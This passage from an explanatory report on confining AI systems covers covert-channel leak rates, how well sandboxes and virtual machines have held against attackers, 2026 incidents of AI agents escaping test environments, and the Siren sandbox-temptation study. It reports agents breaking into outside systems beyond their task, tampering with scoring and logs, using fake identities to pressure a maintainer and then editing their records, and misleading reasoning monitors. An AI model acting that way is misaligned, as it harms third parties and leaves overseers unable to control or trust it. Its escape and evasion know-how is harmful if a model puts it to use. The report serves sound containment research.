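| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 93 days | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 3 seconds | 22 hours | 2,500 years |
| 360,000 bits per second (Maurice and colleagues) | under 1 millisecond | 22 seconds | 257 days |

Limiting capacity is therefore a good defense against the theft of a very large model. Even the 2017 channel would have to run at full speed for more than eight months to send a terabyte, and in that time the machine's operators might notice the leak, move the machine or replace the model. At 4,000 bits per second, the fastest of the air-gap rates, a terabyte would take about 63 years. It would take a little over two hours on an ordinary network connection of a gigabit per second.

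The defense is weaker for smaller models. Ten gigabytes would pass through the 2017 channel in two and a half days, so the defense depends partly on whether a system could fit most of its abilities into a much smaller copy. Using several channels at once would also shorten all these times.

Even a very slow channel can leak short messages. Choi and colleagues regard their channel, which carries at most 1 bit per second, as a way to leak short secrets rather than bulk data. At 8 bits per hour, a 256-bit key would leak in 32 hours. A single bit could tell an accomplice to go ahead with a plan. Operators who need to prevent this must remove the channel or the receiver, because no practical speed limit will be low enough.

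### When would a boxed AI have a receiver?

Lampson's service has an owner who wants the data and knows where to look for it. Research on air gaps similarly assumes that someone is trying to receive the data. The attack described by Park and colleagues requires that malicious software has already infected the isolated computer, that nothing interferes with the transmission, and that a receiving device is within range. The developers of a boxed AI meet the first condition themselves when they install a program whose behavior they do not trust, but that program may have nobody waiting for its signals.

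An outside attacker could supply the receiver. A spy or criminal group that wants a model's weights has reason to place a device nearby or rent space on the same cloud hardware, and may welcome the model's help. This would be the threat that the covert-channel researchers studied, but with a possibly superhuman program as the sender.

Another AI could also receive the information, especially if developers run many copies on shared hardware. In a 2026 test, agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged secrets. Two copies of one model might not need to agree on a code beforehand, because each could work out which code the other would choose. Running a system on its own machine makes such exchanges harder, but developers then lose much of the benefit of having copies work together.

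Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, a preprint by an independent researcher, adds the possibility that an agent sends messages to its own later runs. Takashita counted six channels by which one AI agent could carry information past a reset of its working memory. None was the network, so disconnecting it would not have closed any of them. The count comes from a single agent, and other agents will have different channels, but the basic problem is the first leak on Lampson's list. Notes are harmless while they stay in the box, but they become a leak if the operators later run the same system with fewer restrictions and let it read them. Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory would prevent this, but the assistant would then start every task from nothing.

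The receiver may also be a person who receives the message unknowingly. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out that no receiving program is needed when the signal is simple enough for a person to interpret directly. For example, a technician might find a plainly worded message in an error log. The message would then have to persuade the technician to do something, which is a different task from getting the message out.

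Operators can often remove receivers more easily than they can stop a computer from emitting signals. Most of the physical channels that Choi and colleagues compare need a phone, microphone, radio receiver or other sensor nearby or on the same wiring, so a rule against bringing devices into the room helps even with channels nobody has thought of. The rule is harder to apply in a data center, where operators need temperature sensors and power meters to keep the machines running and usually connect those instruments to a network.

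## How well has software isolation held against human attackers?

A program that breaks out of its sandbox does not need a covert channel, because it can use the outside machine's own connections. Criminals, spies and contest entrants have attacked software barriers for decades, often after taking full control of everything inside. That puts them in much the same position as a hostile AI in a sandbox, so their results show how well isolation works against opponents with human-level intelligence.

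### The kinds of barrier and what each one trusts

Operating systems separate running programs, called processes, by giving each its own memory. The processor checks every memory access against tables maintained by the kernel, the core of the operating system. A process must also send a request to the kernel to open a file or send data. Isolation therefore depends on both the kernel and the processor working correctly. The kernel handles several hundred kinds of request, and a flaw in how it handles any one of them can give a process control of the whole machine.

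A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and the other programs on the machine. Containers start quickly because they share one kernel, but a single flaw in that kernel can let an attacker escape from any of them.

Browser sandboxes also rely on the kernel, but they let the confined program request very little from it. Chrome and Edge are designed on the assumption that a malicious website may take over the process that displays it. They remove nearly all of that process's rights and make it send its requests to a more privileged part of the browser. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the display process and another to get past the privileged part or the kernel.

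A virtual machine, or guest, has its own kernel. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, gives each guest a share of the memory of the real machine, or host. A companion program usually supplies imitation devices, such as a disk and a network card. To break out, an attacker who controls the guest's kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the imitation devices or other code on the host that handles the guest's data. Engineers call a successful breakout a virtual-machine escape.

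Developers can also put the confined program on its own computer behind a firewall, but they then have to trust the firewall and every service that the computer may contact. A one-way data link, or data diode, is stricter. The optical version is a fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. No software fault can make the sensor emit light, so data cannot flow backwards. This is a physical version of noninterference. Because data flows only one way, a box that must answer questions needs a second link, which reopens the path that most worries the designers.

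An air gap removes the network link. Isolation then depends on the people who carry drives and laptops across the gap and on the software that reads what they bring.

### How much code has to be right

Security engineers often compare barriers by how much code must work correctly. The Linux kernel's source code passed 40 million lines in early 2025, although most of these are drivers and other parts that any one machine never loads. In 2020, Amazon's engineers described Firecracker, a program they had written to run very small virtual machines (microVMs). They counted about 50,000 lines of code in Firecracker and more than 1.4 million in QEMU, the usual program for supplying a virtual machine's imitation devices. Both normally work with KVM, the part of Linux that acts as a hypervisor, which had another 120,000 lines.

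| Barrier | What has to work correctly | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Processes and containers | The shared kernel and the processor | Part of Linux's 40 million lines |
| Browser sandbox | The browser's privileged part, the kernel and the processor | Millions of lines |
| Virtual machine with QEMU | QEMU, KVM, the host kernel and the processor | 1.5 million lines, plus the host kernel |
| Virtual machine with Firecracker | Firecracker, KVM, the host kernel and the processor | 170,000 lines, plus the host kernel |
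| Separate computer | The firewall and every service within reach | Depends on the services |
| One-way optical link | The optical parts and their installation | No code enforces the direction |
| Air gap | People, and software that reads what they carry | No code in the gap itself |

The more code a barrier contains, the more likely it is to have a flaw that an attacker can use to escape. In a simple model, such flaws occur at random with density *d* per line, so a barrier of *L* lines has none with probability e^(−*dL*). If there were one flaw per 100,000 lines on average, a barrier of 10,000 lines, roughly the size of the formally verified kernel seL4, would have a 90 per cent chance of containing none. That chance would fall to 18 per cent at 170,000 lines and to less than one in a million at 1.5 million lines. Nobody knows the true density, and it varies with the programming language,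 the testing and the age of the code.

CNews' *Где остановится атака* (2026), a Russian comparison of virtualization systems, points out that KVM runs with the same privileges as the rest of the Linux kernel, including its networking code. Attackers can therefore ignore KVM's 120,000 lines and look for a flaw in any other kernel code that handles data from a guest, which is why the phrase "plus the host kernel" in the table is important.

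### Containers and browsers

Containers have had a poor record recently. In November 2025, AWS (2025) distributed fixes for runc, the program that starts most Linux containers. In spring 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux system. It affected essentially every Linux system shipped since 2017, according to Srnka's *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*. A related group of kernel flaws, Dirty Frag, followed in May.

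Srnka's company sells sandboxes built on virtual machines, so he has a commercial interest in saying that they withstood Copy Fail, but his argument is sound. An attacker who used the flaw inside a virtual machine would take over only the guest's kernel and would still have to get past the hypervisor. Other companies no longer count containers as barriers. Vercel (2026), a cloud company, runs customers' code in a container inside a Firecracker virtual machine, and its bounty program does not pay for escapes from the container alone.

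Contest results suggest that browser sandboxes are harder to break than containers. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, pays for working attacks that use zero-days, flaws that the product's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. The organizer's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day One Results* (2026) reports that at the May 2026 contest, one researcher combined four flaws to escape the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser and won $175,000. Another researcher won $50,000 for defeating NVIDIA's container software with a single flaw.

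### Virtual machines

Virtual machines are the strongest barrier that cloud companies routinely place between customers who share a computer, but researchers have been finding ways to escape them for many years. For example, VENOM, disclosed in 2015, was a flaw in QEMU's emulation of a floppy-disk drive, a device that almost no virtual machine needed.

Attackers used virtual machine escapes against real victims in 2025. On 4 March, Broadcom released patches for three flaws in its VMware products, including ESXi, a hypervisor that many companies run in their own data centers. CERT-EU warned in *Security Advisory 2025-005* (2025) that attackers were already using the flaws to get from a virtual machine to its host. The attackers first needed administrator rights inside the virtual machine (Rapid7, 2025), but a confined AI might well have those from the start.

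In December 2025, the security firm Huntress investigated an intrusion in which attackers used a set of VMware ESXi exploits. *The Great VM Escape*, its report, concludes that they probably got in through a SonicWall VPN. According to SecurityWeek, the exploits covered 155 builds of ESXi, and timestamps suggest that someone had written them by February 2024. If so, whoever had them could break out of a virtual machine for about a year before VMware's customers knew about the flaws. More than 30,000 internet-exposed servers might still have been vulnerable in January 2026, ten months after patches came out.

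Two escapes disclosed in 2026 affected KVM, which much of the cloud industry uses. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim found one of them, Januscape, in memory-management code that had been in Linux since 2010. Most installations never run this code, according to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*. A guest can reach it only if the operator allows nested virtualization, meaning virtual machines inside virtual machines. Clubic's *Louer une VM suffit pour faire planter tout un serveur cloud* reports that the published demonstration crashes the host and taking full control requires a second flaw.

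In October, Paulos Yibelo disclosed PwnEscape, a flaw he had found with the help of an AI model and used to take full control of a host from a Firecracker guest. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that the flaw is in the host kernel's networking code, outside both Firecracker and KVM. None of the 170,000 lines of code in the table was at fault. The flaw affects kernels going back to version 4.4, released in January 2016.

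His demonstration left out Firecracker's second barrier, a companion program called the jailer, which limits what an attacker can do after taking over Firecracker. But the jailer uses security features of the host kernel, so both barriers depend on the component that contained the flaw. AWS said that PwnEscape did not affect its main cloud services. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that the researchers demonstrated only a leak of the host's memory on Vercel's live systems, and achieved full control on their own laboratory machines. Clubic found no publicly established case of malicious use.

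### What the prizes show

Bounties give a rough idea of how scarce escapes are. Google (2024) offered $250,000 for a full escape from KVM, and later paid Kim that amount for Januscape. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) listed prizes of $250,000 for Microsoft's Hyper-V, $150,000 for ESXi, $100,000 for Firecracker and $50,000 for KVM.

Nobody had broken ESXi at Pwn2Own before 2025, when two teams succeeded. In 2026 one attempt succeeded and another failed. The winner also took over a second virtual machine on the same host, which raised the prize to $200,000. The full schedule in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists no attempts on Hyper-V, Firecracker or KVM.

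The lack of entries is weak evidence that these three are secure. A researcher with a KVM escape could earn five times as much from Google. The sponsor also sets the bounty, which may differ greatly from the cost of finding the flaw or its value to a criminal. Vercel paid Yibelo its maximum of $50,000, while Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* quotes an engineer who thought the flaw would fetch $1 million underground. Yibelo's AI model fees were less than $700, not counting the researchers' own work.

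### Flaws beneath the software

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of flaw in the processors that all these software barriers depend on. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. But the discarded work can still change the contents of the cache, a small store of recently used data, and a program can detect the change by timing its own memory accesses.

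Meltdown used this effect to read the kernel's memory from an ordinary process, including from inside containers, mainly on Intel processors. Spectre causes the processor to make a wrong prediction while running another program, which leaves traces of that program's secrets. Google's researchers used Spectre to read a host's memory from inside a KVM virtual machine at about 1,500 bytes per second.

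Processors had used this technique since the 1990s, and software that correctly followed the manufacturers' manuals was still vulnerable. The flaws support the pessimists' premise that designers' models leave out real channels. Their effect is limited, however, because they let a program read secrets, such as a password, but don't directly let it change anything or send data out.

Manufacturers redesigned later processors to stop Meltdown, but Spectre has been harder to eliminate. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated VMScape, a Spectre variant that reads QEMU's memory from inside a virtual machine. On one AMD processor, it read 32 bytes per second. At that rate, reading a 256-bit key takes one second and reading a gigabyte takes about a year.

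### Crossing an air gap

Stuxnet is the best-known program to have crossed an air gap. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It spread on USB drives, among other ways, and used four zero-day flaws in Windows. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not acknowledged it.

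Stuxnet had to work largely without outside instructions, since its makers could not count on a connection to the plant. But they knew in detail which equipment the plant used and could test the program on similar machines. People also carried it across the air gap, knowingly or not. To escape the same way, a boxed AI would need someone to carry a drive out of the room and plug it into another computer.

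Infected drives can carry stolen data out as well. In 2021, the security firm ESET reviewed 17 known toolkits for attacking air-gapped networks. All used USB drives, and ESET found no evidence that any used the sound, light or radio channels that academic researchers have demonstrated. Attackers may not need those channels while people keep carrying drives in and out, but they might try them if removable media were banned.

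One-way optical links have a better public record than software isolation. No widely reported attack has sent data backwards through one, although data can still bypass the link on a portable drive or through a forgotten cable.

### What is missing from the record

Public reports include only the escapes that somebody noticed and disclosed. The owners of the ESXi exploits had good reason to keep them secret, and Kaspersky's *Three VMware vulnerabilities* notes that neither Broadcom nor Microsoft named the attackers or victims in the March 2025 case. An intelligence agency with a working escape from a major cloud service would probably use it rarely, to avoid revealing it.

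The record is also biased in the other direction, because attacks that a virtual machine contains don't make headlines and researchers seldom publish months of failed work. Contest organizers correct for this a little by announcing the attempts in advance and reporting the failures, but entrants choose targets they think they already have a working attack for. The rise in zero-days at the Berlin contest, from 28 in 2025 to 47 in 2026, does not show that isolation got worse, because the organizers had also added several categories of AI product.

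Cloud companies have rented virtual machines to strangers since 2006, and there is no publicly confirmed case at any of the largest providers of a criminal escaping from one customer's machine into another's. That is a good record against ordinary criminals, who can usually steal a password with less effort, but it is less reassuring about a stronger attacker. Hosts that allowed nested virtualization were open to Januscape for up to 16 years, and as far as is known, the barrier held only because no attacker found the flaw. In the terms used earlier, *N*, the number of missed routes, was at least one throughout that time, and human attackers had a low *q*.

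### Does isolation always break in the end?

Attackers have broken containers, browser sandboxes, hypervisors and processors, and some of the flaws were more than ten years old. These failures occurred across thousands of installations and many versions of each product. Even if every barrier eventually fails, a developer testing an AI needs only one installation to hold for a limited time.

That developer can also remove many of the features attackers have used. Januscape required nested virtualization and PwnEscape required a virtual network card, and an AI that only answers questions needs neither. Cloud companies have to offer such features because customers pay for them. The most useful AI systems, such as those that write and run software for customers, need more of these features, so their developers can remove fewer of them.

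On a more hopeful reading, breaks are expensive, engineers repair them, and they become rarer as the trusted part shrinks. The browser attack that needed four flaws and the large bounties suggest that breaks are expensive, though PwnEscape suggests that costs are falling. Repair works well for operators who act quickly. Linux developers repaired Januscape about three weeks before its public disclosure, while thousands of ESXi owners apparently left known flaws open for months. But repairing a flaw does not contain an AI that has already escaped.

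The evidence that smaller code is safer is encouraging but limited. AWS disclosed two flaws in the Firecracker project itself in 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes one in the jailer. The other, which AWS (2026) credits Anthropic with reporting, affected an optional component that is off by default. With PwnEscape, that makes three problems in one year, all outside the small part that every Firecracker guest uses. We would expect this pattern if small, carefully written code has few flaws and attackers have to look in the larger systems around it, though fewer people may also have attacked the small part.

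Human attackers could also buy or download the software they were attacking and practice on their own machines. Yibelo's team crashed a server and its virtual machines while developing PwnEscape, which did them little harm because the server was theirs. A boxed AI can practice like this only if its operators give it the tools to build a copy of its box.

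## What happened when the AI agents of 2026 were put in sandboxes?

Until recently, nearly everyone who attacked software isolation was human. In July 2026, AI developers began to disclose that their own AI agents had reached other people's computers from environments that should have confined them. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running commands and using the results to choose what to do next. It can do much more than the question-answering model in the locked room. Most of the incidents occurred in cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computers. The testers had told the agents to break into something and had switched off the filters that stop released products from helping with such work.

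Some of these agents broke through a barrier, while others used access that somebody had left open. The cases also differ in what they show about whether an agent can leave and whether it is inclined to.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent had its own sandbox and no permitted route to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and gained internet access. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes most of this to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

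METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, a storage channel in Lampson's terms. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

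The agents were trying to get a good score. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

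About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, though they may not all have refused. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a copy of the findings posted on LessWrong, quotes one agent that judged another's activity malicious and declined to take part.

In this case, the models broke through a barrier. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure, on 21 July, that they had used a zero-day flaw to get out. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned this when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

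The behavior that led to the Hugging Face intrusion had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

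### Claude and the open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. Within about a day, the reviewers found three incidents, across six runs, where Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations.

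The test machines were supposed to be on a network with no outside connection, but they had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access. It could reach the internet without defeating any isolation software.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The two organizations that Anthropic reached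 had not noticed anything.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. This brought the total to seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This doesn't measure how often Claude leaves a sandbox when it can, because many of the agents may have had no open connection, or no difficulty that would make them look for one.

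In July, Anthropic said the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. Anthropic later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. To check its explanation, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and made it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

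The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

### A faster warning in September

OpenAI had another breach on 20 September, this time in a training run. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI received a warning within 15 minutes but took about two and a half hours to stop the run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

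The warning came much sooner than in July, but two and a half hours is long enough to send a very large model out over an ordinary network connection. The reported contact with a chatbot is far less serious than that would be.

Morris's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* also mentions boundary violations in evaluations of models from Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

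### When the testers had granted internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a serious incident in July that involved no containment failure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

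In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. One agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the nine runs are not independent evidence about Mythos 5. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think the task had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

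AISI kept the agents in virtual machines to protect its own systems. None of them tried to break out, so the incident gives no evidence about how strong that barrier was. It is evidence about the agents' inclinations, and about the danger of giving an agent a network connection and assuming it will only download tools.

### How the operators found out

| Incident | What let the agents reach outside systems | Who or what raised the alarm | Time taken |
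|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | A flaw in shared infrastructure | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's investigation | About a week after the attack for OpenAI to identify its agents |
| Anthropic, January to July | An internet connection left open by mistake | A later review of transcripts | Up to about seven months |
| OpenAI, September | A filter that the agent got past | A warning during the run | 15 minutes to the warning, about two and a half hours to the stop |
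| AISI, July | Internet access granted on purpose | A security alert about outgoing data | Up to three days to the alert, then an hour to end all runs |

Defense in depth depends on someone noticing when a barrier has failed. In July, none of the three organizations had a monitor that stopped the agents as they acted. OpenAI and Anthropic say safeguards on their released products would have caught or blocked the July behavior, but testers had switched many of them off to measure what the models could do.

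Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts. Those that can block an action before it happens caught the behavior reliably. Others, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had written that its environment was simulated and the monitors treated this as true. These monitors are trusted components, but part of their input comes from the system they monitor. As far as Anthropic could tell, Mythos 5 misled them without trying to evade oversight. A system that was trying to evade it could word its reasoning to mislead them.

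### What the developers changed

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one, and says the stricter standards caused great cost and delay. SecurityWeek reports that code written by models must now run in stronger sandboxes, and that OpenAI redrew its network boundaries so that a single compromised workload cannot give access to the internet or to internal networks. OpenAI also planned to run regular automated attacks on its own defenses.

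On 23 October, OpenAI described a move to training frontier models without live internet access. If the company enforces this properly, the change removes the outside connection that all these incidents required, but it also limits what agents can do. The change does not by itself protect OpenAI's internal network, parts of which the agents compromised in July.

Outsiders have verified only some of this. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR says OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check what the agents did on the networks. These reviews support OpenAI's account of the attack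 but cannot confirm that an environment built months later is secure.

A commenter on LessWrong complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States. Anthropic's broader agreement with METR runs for at least eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators.

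Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent internal evaluations found no case in which a model had broken through Anthropic's own sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used misconfigurations, but none of these cases compromised outside systems.

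Anthropic also asked outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment has no internet access, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. Testers should also check that each exercise has a solution, since an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look beyond the permitted area. Prompts should tell the model not to access the internet, rather than claim that it has no access, because if that claim is false, the model has a reason to think that everything it finds is part of the exercise.

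AISI decided to require testers to justify internet access each time, rather than grant it by default. It also began introducing finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained.

Australian government guidance of 12 November, *Securing AI testing environments*, similarly advises testers to work out in advance how an agent might misuse its tools, to give it few permissions and short-lived credentials, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. The British government announced plans in October that, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, include ways to contain incidents involving agents and changes to a cyber security bill to cover the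 reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

### Siren: will an agent leave if it easily can?

On 24 November, Anthropic published Siren, a study of how agents behave when their sandbox has an obvious flaw. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that Oscar O'Rahilly, Darya Kaviani and their colleagues built 26 weakened sandboxes of five types, from light separation to full virtual machines. Each contained a configuration error or a publicly known flaw that was easy to find. The whole experiment ran inside a second sandbox with no outside connection.

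The researchers used these sandboxes to create more than 1,700 scenarios. In each one, the agent had a routine system-administration job, and some jobs could not be finished from inside the sandbox. The researchers placed something useful outside it, such as a file, a login credential or an imitation of an internet service. The instructions might urge the agent to search thoroughly or stress that the work was urgent, but never gave it permission to leave. Claude helped write these temptations, and AI judges rejected any that were unrealistic or could count as permission.

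The study counted how often an agent looked outside the sandbox or tried to leave it, how often it used the bait, and how often it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allowed. Anthropic calls the last of these misaligned use. The study tested six Claude models without the safeguards included in released products.

Four recent models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios and misused what they found in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. The misuse rate was 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, in a typical case of misuse an agent read a credential outside the sandbox and used it to run a command, convinced that its task allowed this.

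News coverage concentrated on misuse. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), for example, presents the misuse figures as how often each model "went rogue". The higher figures matter more for confinement, because a sandbox built to keep an agent away from certain files has failed once the agent reads them, whatever it does next. Not every attempt to reach outside succeeds, but even the recent models tested the boundary in a fifth to a third of the scenarios.

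Anthropic points out that these percentages do not estimate how often agents leave sandboxes in ordinary use. The researchers chose easy flaws and wrote instructions to tempt the models. Phrases urging a wider search may have prompted some of the behavior, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*.

The models often suspected that they were being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. In their written reasoning, the four recent models raised the possibility in 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios, and Sonnet 5.5 did so most often. The two earlier models did so in 29 and 36 per cent. The recent models also behaved better, and Anthropic cannot tell whether suspicion made them more careful or whether their training produced both the suspicion and the care.

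*Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) reports O'Rahilly's remark that, in other Anthropic experiments, Claude sometimes followed the rules better when it believed a situation was real. This is a more reassuring possibility, but the reruns of the Mythos 5 incident are a reason for caution, because clearer signs that the situation was real made little difference to that model until they were unmistakable.

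### What stating the rules achieved

The researchers then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' standing instructions. Some rules banned reading the host computer's files outside the workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task and sending data to unapproved destinations. The agent also had to stop and report when it lacked access it needed. With these instructions, the models reached outside 68 to 96 per cent less often. The rate fell to about 2 per cent or less for the recent models, but Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

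Giving the agents a way to report a flaw also reduced attempts to leave by 7 to 33 percentage points. When the researchers added a second tool, which showed whether another model had already reported the flaw, the recent models reached outside in 1.1 to 10 per cent of scenarios.

A developer can adopt both measures with almost no effort, and the results suggest that some agents cross boundaries because nobody has told them where the boundaries are. But written rules help only if the agent tends to follow them. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that Anthropic, in the documentation for its managed agents, does not count a model's behavior as a security control and advises customers to restrict network access to the destinations an agent needs.

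Anthropic can only partly explain the decline in misuse. It had trained the newer models not to cross boundaries, but says this doesn't fully account for the result with Mythos 5.2. Training can also increase misuse. In an experiment Anthropic described in August, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's production models did not go as far in the same simulations.

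A newer model can be less restrained than an older one. In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation with its cyber filters off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model, without being asked, completed an attack on software outside its assigned targets in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 per cent. Siren covers only Claude models, so its results may not apply to systems from other developers.

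### What the incidents suggest about stronger systems

Suppose a sandbox has a usable route out with probability *r*, the agent finds it with probability *q*, and the agent uses it with probability *u*. The chance of an escape in one run is *r* × *q* × *u*. Siren sets *r* at 1 and keeps *q* high, so it mainly measures *u*. If *u* is 1 per cent, an agent will escape a sandbox with an obvious flaw about once in every hundred runs, which is a lot for a developer who runs thousands of agents.

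Pessimists about boxing worry about a system that wants to leave, for which *u* is close to 1. The recent Claude models' low rate of misuse is evidence of progress in motivation selection, the other half of Bostrom's classification, but it is not evidence that a box would hold such a system. A confined system that had hostile aims and understood its situation well could also score well on Siren by declining the bait whenever it suspected a test.

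The incidents provide more evidence about *r* and *q*. AISI found in March that advanced models could often escape from misconfigured sandboxes when testers asked them to, and since then agents have got past real barriers that nobody asked them to attack. In April, the institute put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This supports the pessimists' view that a strong reasoner can learn a good deal about the outside world from information its designers leave in the sandbox.

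Some conditions in July favored the agents. Like Thompson's evolving circuits, they had many trials on the real equipment and a score to aim at. They could also share discoveries, so once one agent found a route out, others could soon use it. OpenAI had also not acted on earlier signs of escape. A developer could remove much of this advantage by running fewer agents, separating them properly and stopping the whole experiment at the first sign of an escape.

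The agents used a software flaw, a mistaken network setting and a weak filter, much as human attackers would have. None of the published accounts involves unknown physics or a signal across an air gap. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and this seems right. Optimists can fairly say that the year's failures are not evidence against a well-built sandbox with no network connection.

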